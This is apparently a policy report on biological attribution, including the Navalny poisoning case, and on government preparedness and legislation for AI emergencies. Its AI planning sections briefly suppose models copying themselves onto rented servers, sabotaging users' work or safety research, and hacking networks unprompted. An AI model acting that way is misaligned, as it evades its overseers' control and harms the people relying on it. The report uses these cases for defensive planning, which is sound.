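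This design is cheaper than a new centre because the laboratories already have experts and sequencing machines. It also covers plant and animal diseases, which a centre built around human pathogens might neglect. The main risk is inconsistent testing. In the anthrax investigation, each contractor followed its own procedure, and a larger network could easily repeat that mistake.

King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* says the consortium gives Britain its first coordinated way to tell a natural outbreak from an accident or attack, but criticises the government for saying little about how its health, defence and intelligence bodies will work together. The criticism is better supported than the praise because the consortium is not yet operational.

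### Activity and performance

The ministry offered up to £1 million for research in December 2024, and by July 2026 it had commissioned £1.5 million of work. The UK government reports that this and other work produced faster ways to spot anomalies in genomes and improved its ability to recognise organisms grown in a laboratory. It does not quantify the improvement. The consortium's second annual conference drew more than 150 people from six countries, who studied the anthrax letters and the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

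Most of these achievements are activities. They may be necessary, but they do not show how well the network would perform.

| Progress by July 2026 | Type of measure | What would show performance |
|---|---|---|
| £1.5m of research commissioned | Activity | Error rates on samples the developers had never seen |
| First tool in use across the network | Activity | Share of engineered genomes found, and number of false alarms |
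| Draft procedures, including chain of custody | Activity | Complete custody records in a surprise exercise |
| First computer-based exercise in detecting engineering, with Canada's public health agency | Performance, but without published scores | Scores for each laboratory, repeated every year |
| Initial operation planned for 2027 | Target | Time from receiving a sample to confirming an alert |

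The exercise with Canada is the most useful item because it sets a baseline for later results. Dstl had also planned an outside check in autumn 2024 of an interim set of tools. The government's July report includes no scores from either. Over the following year, the consortium intends to test its newer tools and hold a tabletop exercise to rehearse its response to a deliberate release.

False alarms deserve as much attention as missed attacks. Suppose the laboratories sequence 50,000 samples a year and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Specialists would have to investigate about one false alarm a week, in a country that might go decades without a real attack. At one in a hundred, they would face about ten a week and would probably stop treating alerts as urgent.

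### How analysts recognise engineering

Large changes to a genome are the easiest to find. For example, a bacterium may contain a gene from an unrelated species, or a piece of DNA that laboratories commonly use to insert genes. *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons* (Appelt, Rohleder and colleagues, 2021) explains that analysts look for any genetic element that is out of place. They can also examine methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that may differ after engineering.

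Small changes are much harder to interpret. A mutation that makes a bacterium resist an antibiotic can look the same whether it arose in a patient or a scientist introduced it. Scientists can also grow a microbe for many generations under conditions that favour a particular trait and keep the descendants that have it. This technique, called directed evolution, imitates natural selection and need not leave foreign DNA behind.

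A pathogen that was never engineered can also come from a laboratory. The influenza strain that caused the 1977 pandemic closely resembled strains from the 1950s, although influenza normally changes quickly as it spreads. In *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, Lewis, Jordan and colleagues (2020) consider this a sign that people were responsible. Twenty years in a freezer would explain the resemblance, but the genome alone cannot show who stored the virus or why it got out.

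All these methods depend on knowing what is normal. Appelt and colleagues warn that even a high-quality sequence can produce a false result if analysts compare it with a database nobody has checked for errors. A mislabelled entry could make a natural gene look foreign. A gene missing from every database might be artificial or might belong to a microbe nobody has sequenced.

### Tracing the designer

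Once analysts know that someone has altered an organism, they can look for clues to who did it. Biologists can usually achieve the same result in several ways, and their choices reflect their training, habits and equipment. For example, laboratories may prefer different genetic switches or different places to cut the DNA.

Alley and colleagues trained their software to recognise these habits in plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. They had 81,834 plasmids from Addgene, a repository where scientists share their designs. Grouping together the laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids left about 1,300 possible answers. They held back roughly a tenth of the plasmids for a final test. They also avoided splitting plasmids known to be related between the training and test sets, so that the software couldn't succeed by recognising near-copies.

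| Task | New software | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the laboratory | 70.1% | Under 50% for an earlier neural network |
| Include the laboratory among ten suggestions | 84.7% | Roughly 74% for the earlier network and for BLAST |
| Tell American plasmids from foreign ones | 84.2% | 85.1% for BLAST |
| Include the country among three suggestions, for foreign plasmids | 87.7% | 47.0% for always naming the three commonest countries |

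BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar known sequences, did slightly better than the new software at separating American from foreign plasmids, so machine learning is not always worth the extra complexity. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook et al., 2022) reports later progress in naming laboratories, with the best entries in a public competition beating previous models by about ten percentage points.

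Alley and colleagues also checked whether the software's stated confidence matched its accuracy. After an adjustment, the two differed by 1.6 percentage points on average. About one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence should therefore be wrong. That error rate is low enough to help detectives decide which laboratory to visit first, but too high for accusing a country of a biological attack.

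Even that error rate applies only to designs like those in the database. A secret weapons laboratory does not deposit its work in Addgene, so the software could not identify it. The researchers tested a similar case by combining most of one laboratory's plasmid with a gene from another's. The software assigned a 35% probability to its catch-all category for unknown designers, about 3% to the first laboratory and 0.3% to the second. Reassuringly, it did not confidently attribute the plasmid to either laboratory, but this was a single example.

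An attacker could also imitate another laboratory's habits to frame it. The scientists who designed the Addgene plasmids published their designs and had no reason to disguise them, so a high score on that data is little evidence of how well the software would work against a forger. Lewis and colleagues point out that imitation might itself leave traces, but they don't claim to know whether forgers or investigators would have the advantage.

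False accusations could also happen without a forger. Software built to identify a pathogen's designer may select one even if nobody designed the pathogen, so analysts must first establish that it was engineered. The designer may also be innocent if someone else stole the organism or misused a published design. Alley and colleagues advise investigators using tools of this accuracy to rely almost entirely on human expertise.

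### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Genome software cannot help with every biological weapon, because some toxins are small molecules that contain no DNA. Epibatidine, which comes from South American poison dart frogs, is one of them. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that they had found it in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

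The FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) said the analyses had "conclusively confirmed" the presence of epibatidine, which does not occur naturally in Russia. Given its toxicity and Navalny's reported symptoms, the governments judged that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused his death. They reasoned that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because he died in custody. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, had found documents recording abdominal pain, vomiting, convulsions and loss of consciousness in his final hours.

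The governments were right to express less certainty about the cause of death than about the presence of the toxin. They could blame Russia without knowing which laboratory had made the toxin, because their case rests largely on where Navalny was when he died. If he had died in a hotel abroad, the same chemical result would have been much weaker evidence of who killed him.

According to Meduza's *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin* (2026), someone smuggled the samples out of Russia, and several laboratories working independently reached the same conclusion. Their agreement makes a laboratory error unlikely but does not rule out tampering before the samples reached them. The joint statement contains neither measurements nor a record of custody. The recorded symptoms make tampering less plausible, because they match what experts would expect from epibatidine.

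Russia had said that Navalny died of natural causes. After the announcement, its foreign ministry promised to comment once it saw laboratory results and chemical formulas. Russia's envoy to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, dismissed the "absurd insinuations" but offered an expert discussion based on facts (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026). Germany's deputy envoy said Russia had also claimed that Western secret services must have poisoned Navalny (Korczynski, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026).

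The claims of a natural death and a Western poisoning contradict each other. Russia's demand for data is more reasonable, whatever its motives. Publishing the results might persuade undecided countries, but it would also show Russia how Western laboratories detect rare toxins.

Russia also argued that toxins such as epibatidine fall only under the Biological Weapons Convention, which would have put the case beyond the OPCW's reach. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) rejected this argument. Any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory, and the biological treaty may apply too. The five states formally asked Russia for clarification, and Russia replied on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Note by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2026).

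Korczynski went further than the joint statement, telling the OPCW that Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme besides the one behind the nerve agent Novichok. The poisoning alone does not prove this, because chemists have synthesised epibatidine since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, thinks an ordinary laboratory probably made the poison. Britain may have other evidence. In July 2026 it imposed sanctions on seven people and two Russian institutes that it said had helped create the epibatidine or the Novichok used in Salisbury, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026).

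### Whether attribution deters

The British consortium counts deterrence among its three main goals. An attacker who calculates coldly will hold back if

*p* × *C* > *B*

where *p* is the probability of identification, *C* is the cost of the punishment that would follow, and *B* is the benefit of the attack. Better forensics raises *p*. If *C* is close to zero, raising *p* from 20% to 90% makes almost no difference.

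Deterrence probably works best on laboratories that might otherwise be careless, because they have a licence, funding and a reputation to lose. In 2007 investigators attributed a British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease to a leaking pipe at the animal health institute in Pirbright. A laboratory's managers can repair a pipe more easily than they can recover from the scandal of an outbreak.

Russia's record is much less encouraging. Western governments blamed it for the Novichok attack in Salisbury in 2018 and for Navalny's first poisoning in 2020, and they now blame it for his death. After the earlier attacks, the OPCW confirmed that the poison was Novichok but did not formally find Russia in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* concludes that the practical consequences were very small. Russia lost its seat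 on the OPCW's Executive Council only in 2023, after it had invaded Ukraine. *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Russia, blames this impunity for the latest attack.

Attribution may still have deterred other attacks, which would not appear in the public record. If the five governments are right, the poisoners may also have switched from Novichok to a rare frog toxin to avoid identification, in which case fear of forensics changed their choice of weapon but did not prevent the murder.

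Terrorists who plan to claim responsibility may regard identification as publicity, which makes *C* negative, and someone who expects to die in the attack has little to fear from a trial. Lewis and colleagues accept that forensics does little to deter people who intend to claim an attack or who expect to escape the consequences through disinformation. Attribution can still help police find such attackers' accomplices and any remaining stocks before a second attack.

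The consortium can deter potential attackers only if they believe it works. A conference and an unpublished exercise are unlikely to convince a foreign intelligence service. The government could publish overall scores but withhold which alterations its tools miss, since those details would help attackers avoid detection. Lewis and colleagues add that disinformation is less likely to succeed against forensic methods that are public and well understood.

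### A convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit a plant before anyone uses what it makes. The first solid evidence of a secret biological weapons programme may be an outbreak, so attribution has to serve some of the purposes that inspections serve for chemical weapons, although it can begin only after people have fallen ill.

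A country that suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council and supply its evidence. If Russia were accused, it could read that evidence and then veto an investigation, as could any of the other four permanent members. The treaty's members are negotiating ways to strengthen it before a review conference in 2027. Britain reports provisional agreement on most of the proposals, though disputes remain.

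Inspectors would solve only part of the problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member ever has. The OPCW's standing mandate to identify perpetrators also covers only Syria. In January 2026 its investigators concluded that a helicopter controlled by the Syrian air force had carried out an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, which injured 35 people. Syria's new authorities, who had no reason to protect the previous government, helped the investigators.

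The main international alternative for biological attacks is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged attack, and because the Secretary-General decides whether to do so, no country can veto the investigation. The UN has no standing team of investigators, so it chooses experts and laboratories from a list of government nominees. The experts travel to the site, take samples, run preliminary tests, send the samples to the laboratories and write a report. They can help establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. But they need the government's permission to enter a country, and a government with something to hide can refuse.

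Before 2017 the UN knew little about what the nominated laboratories could do. A German project called RefBio has since tested them with invented crises. In a typical exercise, one state accuses another of using a biological weapon, and the laboratories receive food, clinical or environmental samples that may contain plague bacteria, anthrax or the poison ricin. They must identify the agent and then look for signs of deliberate release. By 2021 the tests had shown that some laboratories were noticeably better than others at detecting genetic modifications. RefBio reports overall results without naming the laboratories, which probably encourages them to take part but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whose findings to trust.

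Even if a British laboratory analysed a sample perfectly, a government accused by Britain might not believe the result. Matching results from laboratories on several continents would be harder to dismiss. RefBio is therefore trying to recruit laboratories from more parts of the world, and Britain is paying to train UN experts and to add people from under-represented regions to the list.

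## Planning for crises that cannot be forecast

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, and officials almost entirely abandoned their strategy. Governments preparing for AI emergencies have even less idea of what to expect. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make governments less dependent on forecasts. One is for governments to build expertise and gather information now but leave restrictive rules until later. The other is a method for identifying the capabilities a government would need across many imagined crises.

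### Britain's plan for influenza

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

The main fault lay in how officials chose what to plan for. They wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, and in 2019 they had two for infectious disease in people:

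| Scenario | Casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 32.8 million (half the population) | 820,000 |
| Emerging infectious disease | 2,000 | 200 |

Nobody had planned for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. Officials had modelled the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although their expert committee had warned that it could not estimate the impact of such a disease.

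The smaller scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, and the influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures. Planners therefore never worked out how to trace contacts during a nationwide outbreak, and Britain entered 2020 without a testing and tracing system that it could expand. They had not examined the side effects of a response either. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and no risk assessment had covered such a contraction.

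Official risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked to see it, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and it is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil emergencies unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for several different pandemics. If so, a staff shortage narrowed the range of disasters that Britain prepared for. Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk, and that no government can foresee everything. But a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS, and one more scenario might have covered it.

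The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios and putting the Cabinet Office, rather than a single lead department, in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, would give less weight to how likely each disaster seems, because an unlikely one can still happen.

### Exercise Pegasus

In 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care led Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in Britain's history. On 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, participants worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, a minister told the House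 of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate*, 2026).

The designers kept the disease secret until the exercise, so nobody could prepare the right answers. But they again used a single disease. The UK government expects the lessons to apply to other diseases, too. That is plausible for lessons about how departments share information and make decisions, but less so for those about particular tests or medicines. The exercise took three days spread over six weeks, which cannot reproduce the exhaustion of a long emergency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for an exercise at least every three years that covers several waves of disease over a number of years. Ministers planned a fourth phase of Pegasus, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

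The public still knows very little about how well anyone performed, and the full report is due in winter 2026. The most concrete result so far is that officials validated the Biothreats Radar, a tool that combines outbreak data for 14 departments and agencies, during Pegasus. They then used it in a real hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

Early findings also went into the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March. The new strategy comes with about £1 billion for measures such as vaccines, surveillance and testing, and it prepares for different scenarios, as the inquiry wanted. However, the government describes it as a strategy for rebuilding readiness, not a plan for responding to a pandemic, so it does not set out who would do what.

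Hallett found that governments before 2020 had not learned enough from earlier exercises. The report on the Pegasus exercise therefore matters more than the number of participants, especially if it lists the failures and who must fix them. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee also called for a single national emergency strategy within six months and regular tests across sectors, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans*.

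### Building capacity before writing rules

Planners can study past pandemics, but they have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. Britain's risk assessment is also poorly suited to planning for such a catastrophe. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and any that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, rather than as a possible sudden emergency.

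Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a strategy for governments that cannot tell which AI risks will materialise. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid restrictive regulation for now while acquiring the people, information and flexible powers to regulate well later. The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative" AI, with effects at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution, within ten years.
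2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock leave it to others to defend the first assumption. Their argument depends mostly on the second and fourth. They argue for postponing detailed rules because of uncertainty, but for starting immediately to recruit experts and set up secure laboratories because both take time.

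They recommend several measures:

- Developers would report safety tests and security precautions to a national government office and publish what is less sensitive. Auditors would later check whether companies followed their own policies.
- The law would protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law.
- Congress would give the American testing centre a basis in statute, more money and a broader mandate. Governments would also subsidise independent evaluators.
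- Agencies would hire more experts than they currently need and could keep a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency.
- Governments would set voluntary security standards for AI companies and share intelligence about attempts to steal their models.
- Regulators, rather than legislators, would define which models the rules cover.
- Congress would not block state AI laws before it had decided on a federal approach.

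SB 1047, a California bill, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another law, whereas a regulator could have updated its own definition much faster.

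The strategy is "radical" in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure that had a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI and a 95% chance of wasting the money. That reasoning may justify a much larger budget than any government has now, but it would justify almost every proposal equally well, so it is little help to a minister who has forty good applicants for two hundred jobs and must decide which work to do first.

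### Industry, delay and the misuse of power

Postponing restrictive rules suits AI companies, and several support parts of this agenda. OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested expanding the American testing centre, and neither objected in principle to a Biden-era reporting proposal. Winter and Bullock estimate that the proposal would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

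The essay answers four objections, but not the objection that the measures are convenient for industry, and it presents the companies' support as evidence that the measures are practical. It also explains why companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. They have to put their shareholders first, and companies that agreed on a safety standard could not force a rival to follow it. Bullock (2026) adds that if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies might prefer a government that could regulate competently. The objection still has some force, because companies have little reason to resist a measure that restrains them only later, and their support for a well-staffed regulator may fade the first time it wants to stop a release.

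People who think the danger is close object that the strategy is too slow. Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Its hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. Rules are also hard to undo. They argue that supporters of stricter measures should back the strategy anyway, because an international ban on frontier AI development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

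The last point is persuasive as political advice, but it does not show that waiting is safe. Winter and Bullock oppose blocking state AI laws partly because Congress, which enacted only 27 laws in 2023, is slow to pass anything in their place. That slowness would also make it hard to pass a restriction once a danger had become clear.

An "if-then" rule could help lawmakers prepare for a crisis they cannot forecast. They would agree now on a restriction that takes effect only if something specific happens, such as a model passing a test of its ability to build weapons. Congress would not have to act again in the middle of the crisis. But someone would have to decide whether the condition had been met, and companies and officials could argue about that for months.

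The essay takes the possible misuse of these powers most seriously. Officials might use them too early, or a government might use them to punish opponents and entrench itself. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that testing models and protecting whistleblowers are hard to turn against the public. They also want a law limiting governments to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Bullock concedes that he cannot rule out abuse.

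The strategy deliberately leaves out any major expansion of emergency powers. Its proponents cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need to force a company to change a dangerous model, and they acknowledge that it would want to do so quickly in a real emergency. The omission is substantial, because a government with excellent information but no power to act on it has fewer options than the strategy's name suggests.

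### Listing what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues address the same uncertainty with capability-based planning, a method from defence. Officials can ask who would notice an unreleased model copying itself onto rented servers, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need, even if they don't know how likely this is to happen. If many different crises would require the same capabilities, those capabilities are worth having whichever crisis comes.

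The choice of crises can distort the list of capabilities that planners draw from them. The US government once derived such a list from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorism. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues took four classes of crisis and chose three yes/no questions for each.

| Class of crisis | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
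|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do only a few people have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Are they authorised to use the AI in this way? Does it act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Are they authorised? Do only a few people have access? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few people have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

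Three yes/no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so four classes could produce 32 scenarios, but the pilot's library has slightly fewer than 30. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers preferred the more severe ones.

They then described each capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "compute" might mean ordering a data centre to shut down, and "contain" applied to "deployment" might mean cutting users off from a model. This gave 65 capabilities. For each scenario, a rater gives a capability up to five ratings:

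- **Applicable** (yes or no): does the crisis create a need for it?
- **Deployable** (yes or no): could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary** (yes or no): would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness** (1 to 3): how much would it change the outcome?
- **Side effects** (1 to 3): how much harm would it do to others?

A "no" for deployability does not count against a capability. It means that the government has to prepare it beforehand.

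### How the decision rule changes the ranking

A government can use the same ratings to pursue different aims. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is applicable, is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and is rated at most 2 for side effects. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

The ratings below are invented to show the arithmetic. Both capabilities apply in all four scenarios, and each cell lists effectiveness first and side effects second.

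| Invented scenario | Cut off the model | Mobilise institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A widely used model sabotages its users' work | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Criminals use a model to attack hospital computers | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Terrorists release a virus that a model helped them make | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A minister uses a model to hold on to power illegally | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cutting off the model passes in the first two of the four scenarios, so it scores 50%. It fails in the third because the virus is already spreading, and in the fourth because hospitals and benefit offices depend on the same model. Mobilising institutions, which means getting the right offices to work together, passes in all four and scores 100%.

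A stricter "decisive-only" rule requires an effectiveness of 3, with side effects still at most 2. Under this rule, cutting off the model stays at 50%, but mobilising institutions drops to zero and moves from first place to last, because coordination helps a little in every crisis but ends none of them.

The pilot's ratings showed the same pattern. Mobilising institutions and joint international action led the ranking under nearly every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions dropped to 0.04, while containing a deployed model rose to 0.32, the highest score. If most rules produce the same order, a government could start work on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

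### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They call the results illustrative. With 28 scenarios, a score of 0.04 means a pass in just one, and a pass in a second would double the score.

The most striking result concerns loss of control, where some scenarios made 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable. Suppose a government needed all 12 and had a 90% chance of carrying out each one successfully. If the chances were independent, the probability that everything worked would be:

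0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

A government that was good at each task separately would then fail nearly three times out of four. The count of 12 may be too high, because the raters also called a capability necessary if other essential measures depended on it. It could also be too low, because they never rated the other 52.

Biological and cyber crises looked more manageable than loss of control or concentration of power, because health services and cybersecurity agencies already exist. The researchers measured the gap between what each scenario required and what a government could improvise: 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. But the two lower figures are no reason for complacency, because the researchers assumed a generally competent government. The American cyber defence agency lost about a third of its staff in a year, and Britain struggled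 with covid-19 in 2020 despite having health agencies.

The capabilities that mattered only in the seven existential scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, their deployment or infrastructure. These capabilities overlap with the forceful emergency powers that Winter and Bullock are reluctant to expand. A government that followed only Winter and Bullock's strategy might be well informed and well staffed in the worst crises but have no lawful way to shut anything down.

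More ratings would make the findings more reliable. The full exercise would need 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments from each rater. At ten minutes each, that is about 300 hours, so five experts would need roughly one working year in total. A government could easily afford this, although good experts are hard to spare. It would have to decide which classes of crisis to include, because every scenario counts equally and an omitted class gets no weight. It would also need to update the scenarios, since the American list continued to reflect the fears of the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed.

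### Who would act in an AI emergency

Think tanks have written some of the more detailed plans for AI emergencies. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in Britain, published proposals on preparing for AI security incidents. RAND, an American research organisation, outlined a response to loss of control the following month. According to Mengesha and colleagues, each covers one class of crisis in depth and omits the others. This is less of a problem if a government uses them together. The larger limitation is that a think tank can recommend who should take charge but cannot give an agency the staff or authority to do it.

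Existing institutions leave much of the response to such a crisis undecided. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented servers, its developer or the cloud company would probably be the first to detect it. In Europe the developer might have to report it to the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute would depend on the company to tell it. In the United States, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that the president's advisers would decide how to respond, perhaps after an internal struggle. The cloud company could cut off the account within minutes of identifying it, but it might want a legal order first.

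The people involved would also need to know one another before a crisis begins. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built the networks they needed for the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 only after each crisis had begun. They recommend checking these contacts in advance, including those at AI companies and allied regulators, and naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis, neither of which would cost much.

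Naming a lead institution could repeat one of the mistakes of pandemic planning. Britain's health department led pandemic planning and prepared for a health emergency, but the country also faced an economic and educational one. A cyber agency might manage an AI-assisted attack on a single company, but a model that nobody could control might disrupt banks, hospitals and power stations at once. The Cabinet Office is the more natural choice in Britain for that kind of crisis. It took over AI strategy from the science and technology department in July 2026, and it led that year's assessment of 23 national capabilities for responding to emergencies. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

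## Proposals for a permanent institution

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, were created by government decision, so a later government could close either without a legislative vote. Some members of Congress want a law creating an AI regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model. By early December 2026 they had three serious bills to choose from, which differ mainly on who should test the models. A broader proposal from New Zealand would make one body responsible for every extreme risk, from pandemics to AI.

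### Three bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November (Targeted News Service). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy followed with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. The comparison below relies on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

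| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | No advanced model can come out without approval | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
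| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

FRONTIER's treatment of state laws has changed quickly. The July version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That version's co-sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

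None of the three is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could still veto a bill. Without waiting for legislation, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

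A separate bill from Obernolte would write the testing centre into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it simply by announcing it. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the text from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary would have 60 days after enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. This would be the centre's fourth name in four years. The bill is also meant to authorise funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

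### One model under each bill

In a hypothetical case set in 2029, one of the three bills is fully in force and a company finishes training a model that is unusually good at virology. The company wants its engineers to start using it immediately and its customers to have it in six weeks.

Under FRONTIER, an independent verification organisation would examine the model. In an earlier draft, these organisations were expected to look at cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. The verifier might report that the model gives novices some help with growing viruses, though less than a trained colleague would. With no binding federal standard for how much help is too much, the government would have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to block. The company would have strong reason to dispute a decision to block it, because its customers would be waiting.

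MONITOR would also send the model to an independent verifier, but the company could not release it until the government approved. A model with the same ambiguous report would then stay off the market, whereas FRONTIER would probably allow its release. This matters most for alignment, where the evidence is usually ambiguous. But a licensing body can be too cautious, because the public will blame it for approving a product that causes a disaster and will seldom notice when it delays a useful one. Also, if approval is required only for public release, the company's engineers could use the model throughout the review.

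Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators stationed at AI companies would test each model before anyone deployed it, inside the company or outside. Testing before internal deployment would address the risk of a model sabotaging safety research before its release. If a model passed and later broke into another firm's network without being instructed to, its developer would be liable for the harm.

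SAFE could also have affected the company's plans before the model existed. CAISSI could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability growth, because inspectors can check inputs against records, while a company may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it.

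The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every five months, as the British institute found for cyber tasks, it would grow about twelvefold in that time:

2^(18/5) ≈ 12

A new regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards, and one that opened with ten employees could do little to protect the public. Congress could shorten the wait by expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now, since its staff already know advanced AI models.

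The definition of a frontier model also affects whether the imagined company would face any of this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July's FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Act counted later substantial modifications as well as the original training run, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work in two. But a company with a more efficient training method could legitimately stay below it while building an equally dangerous model.

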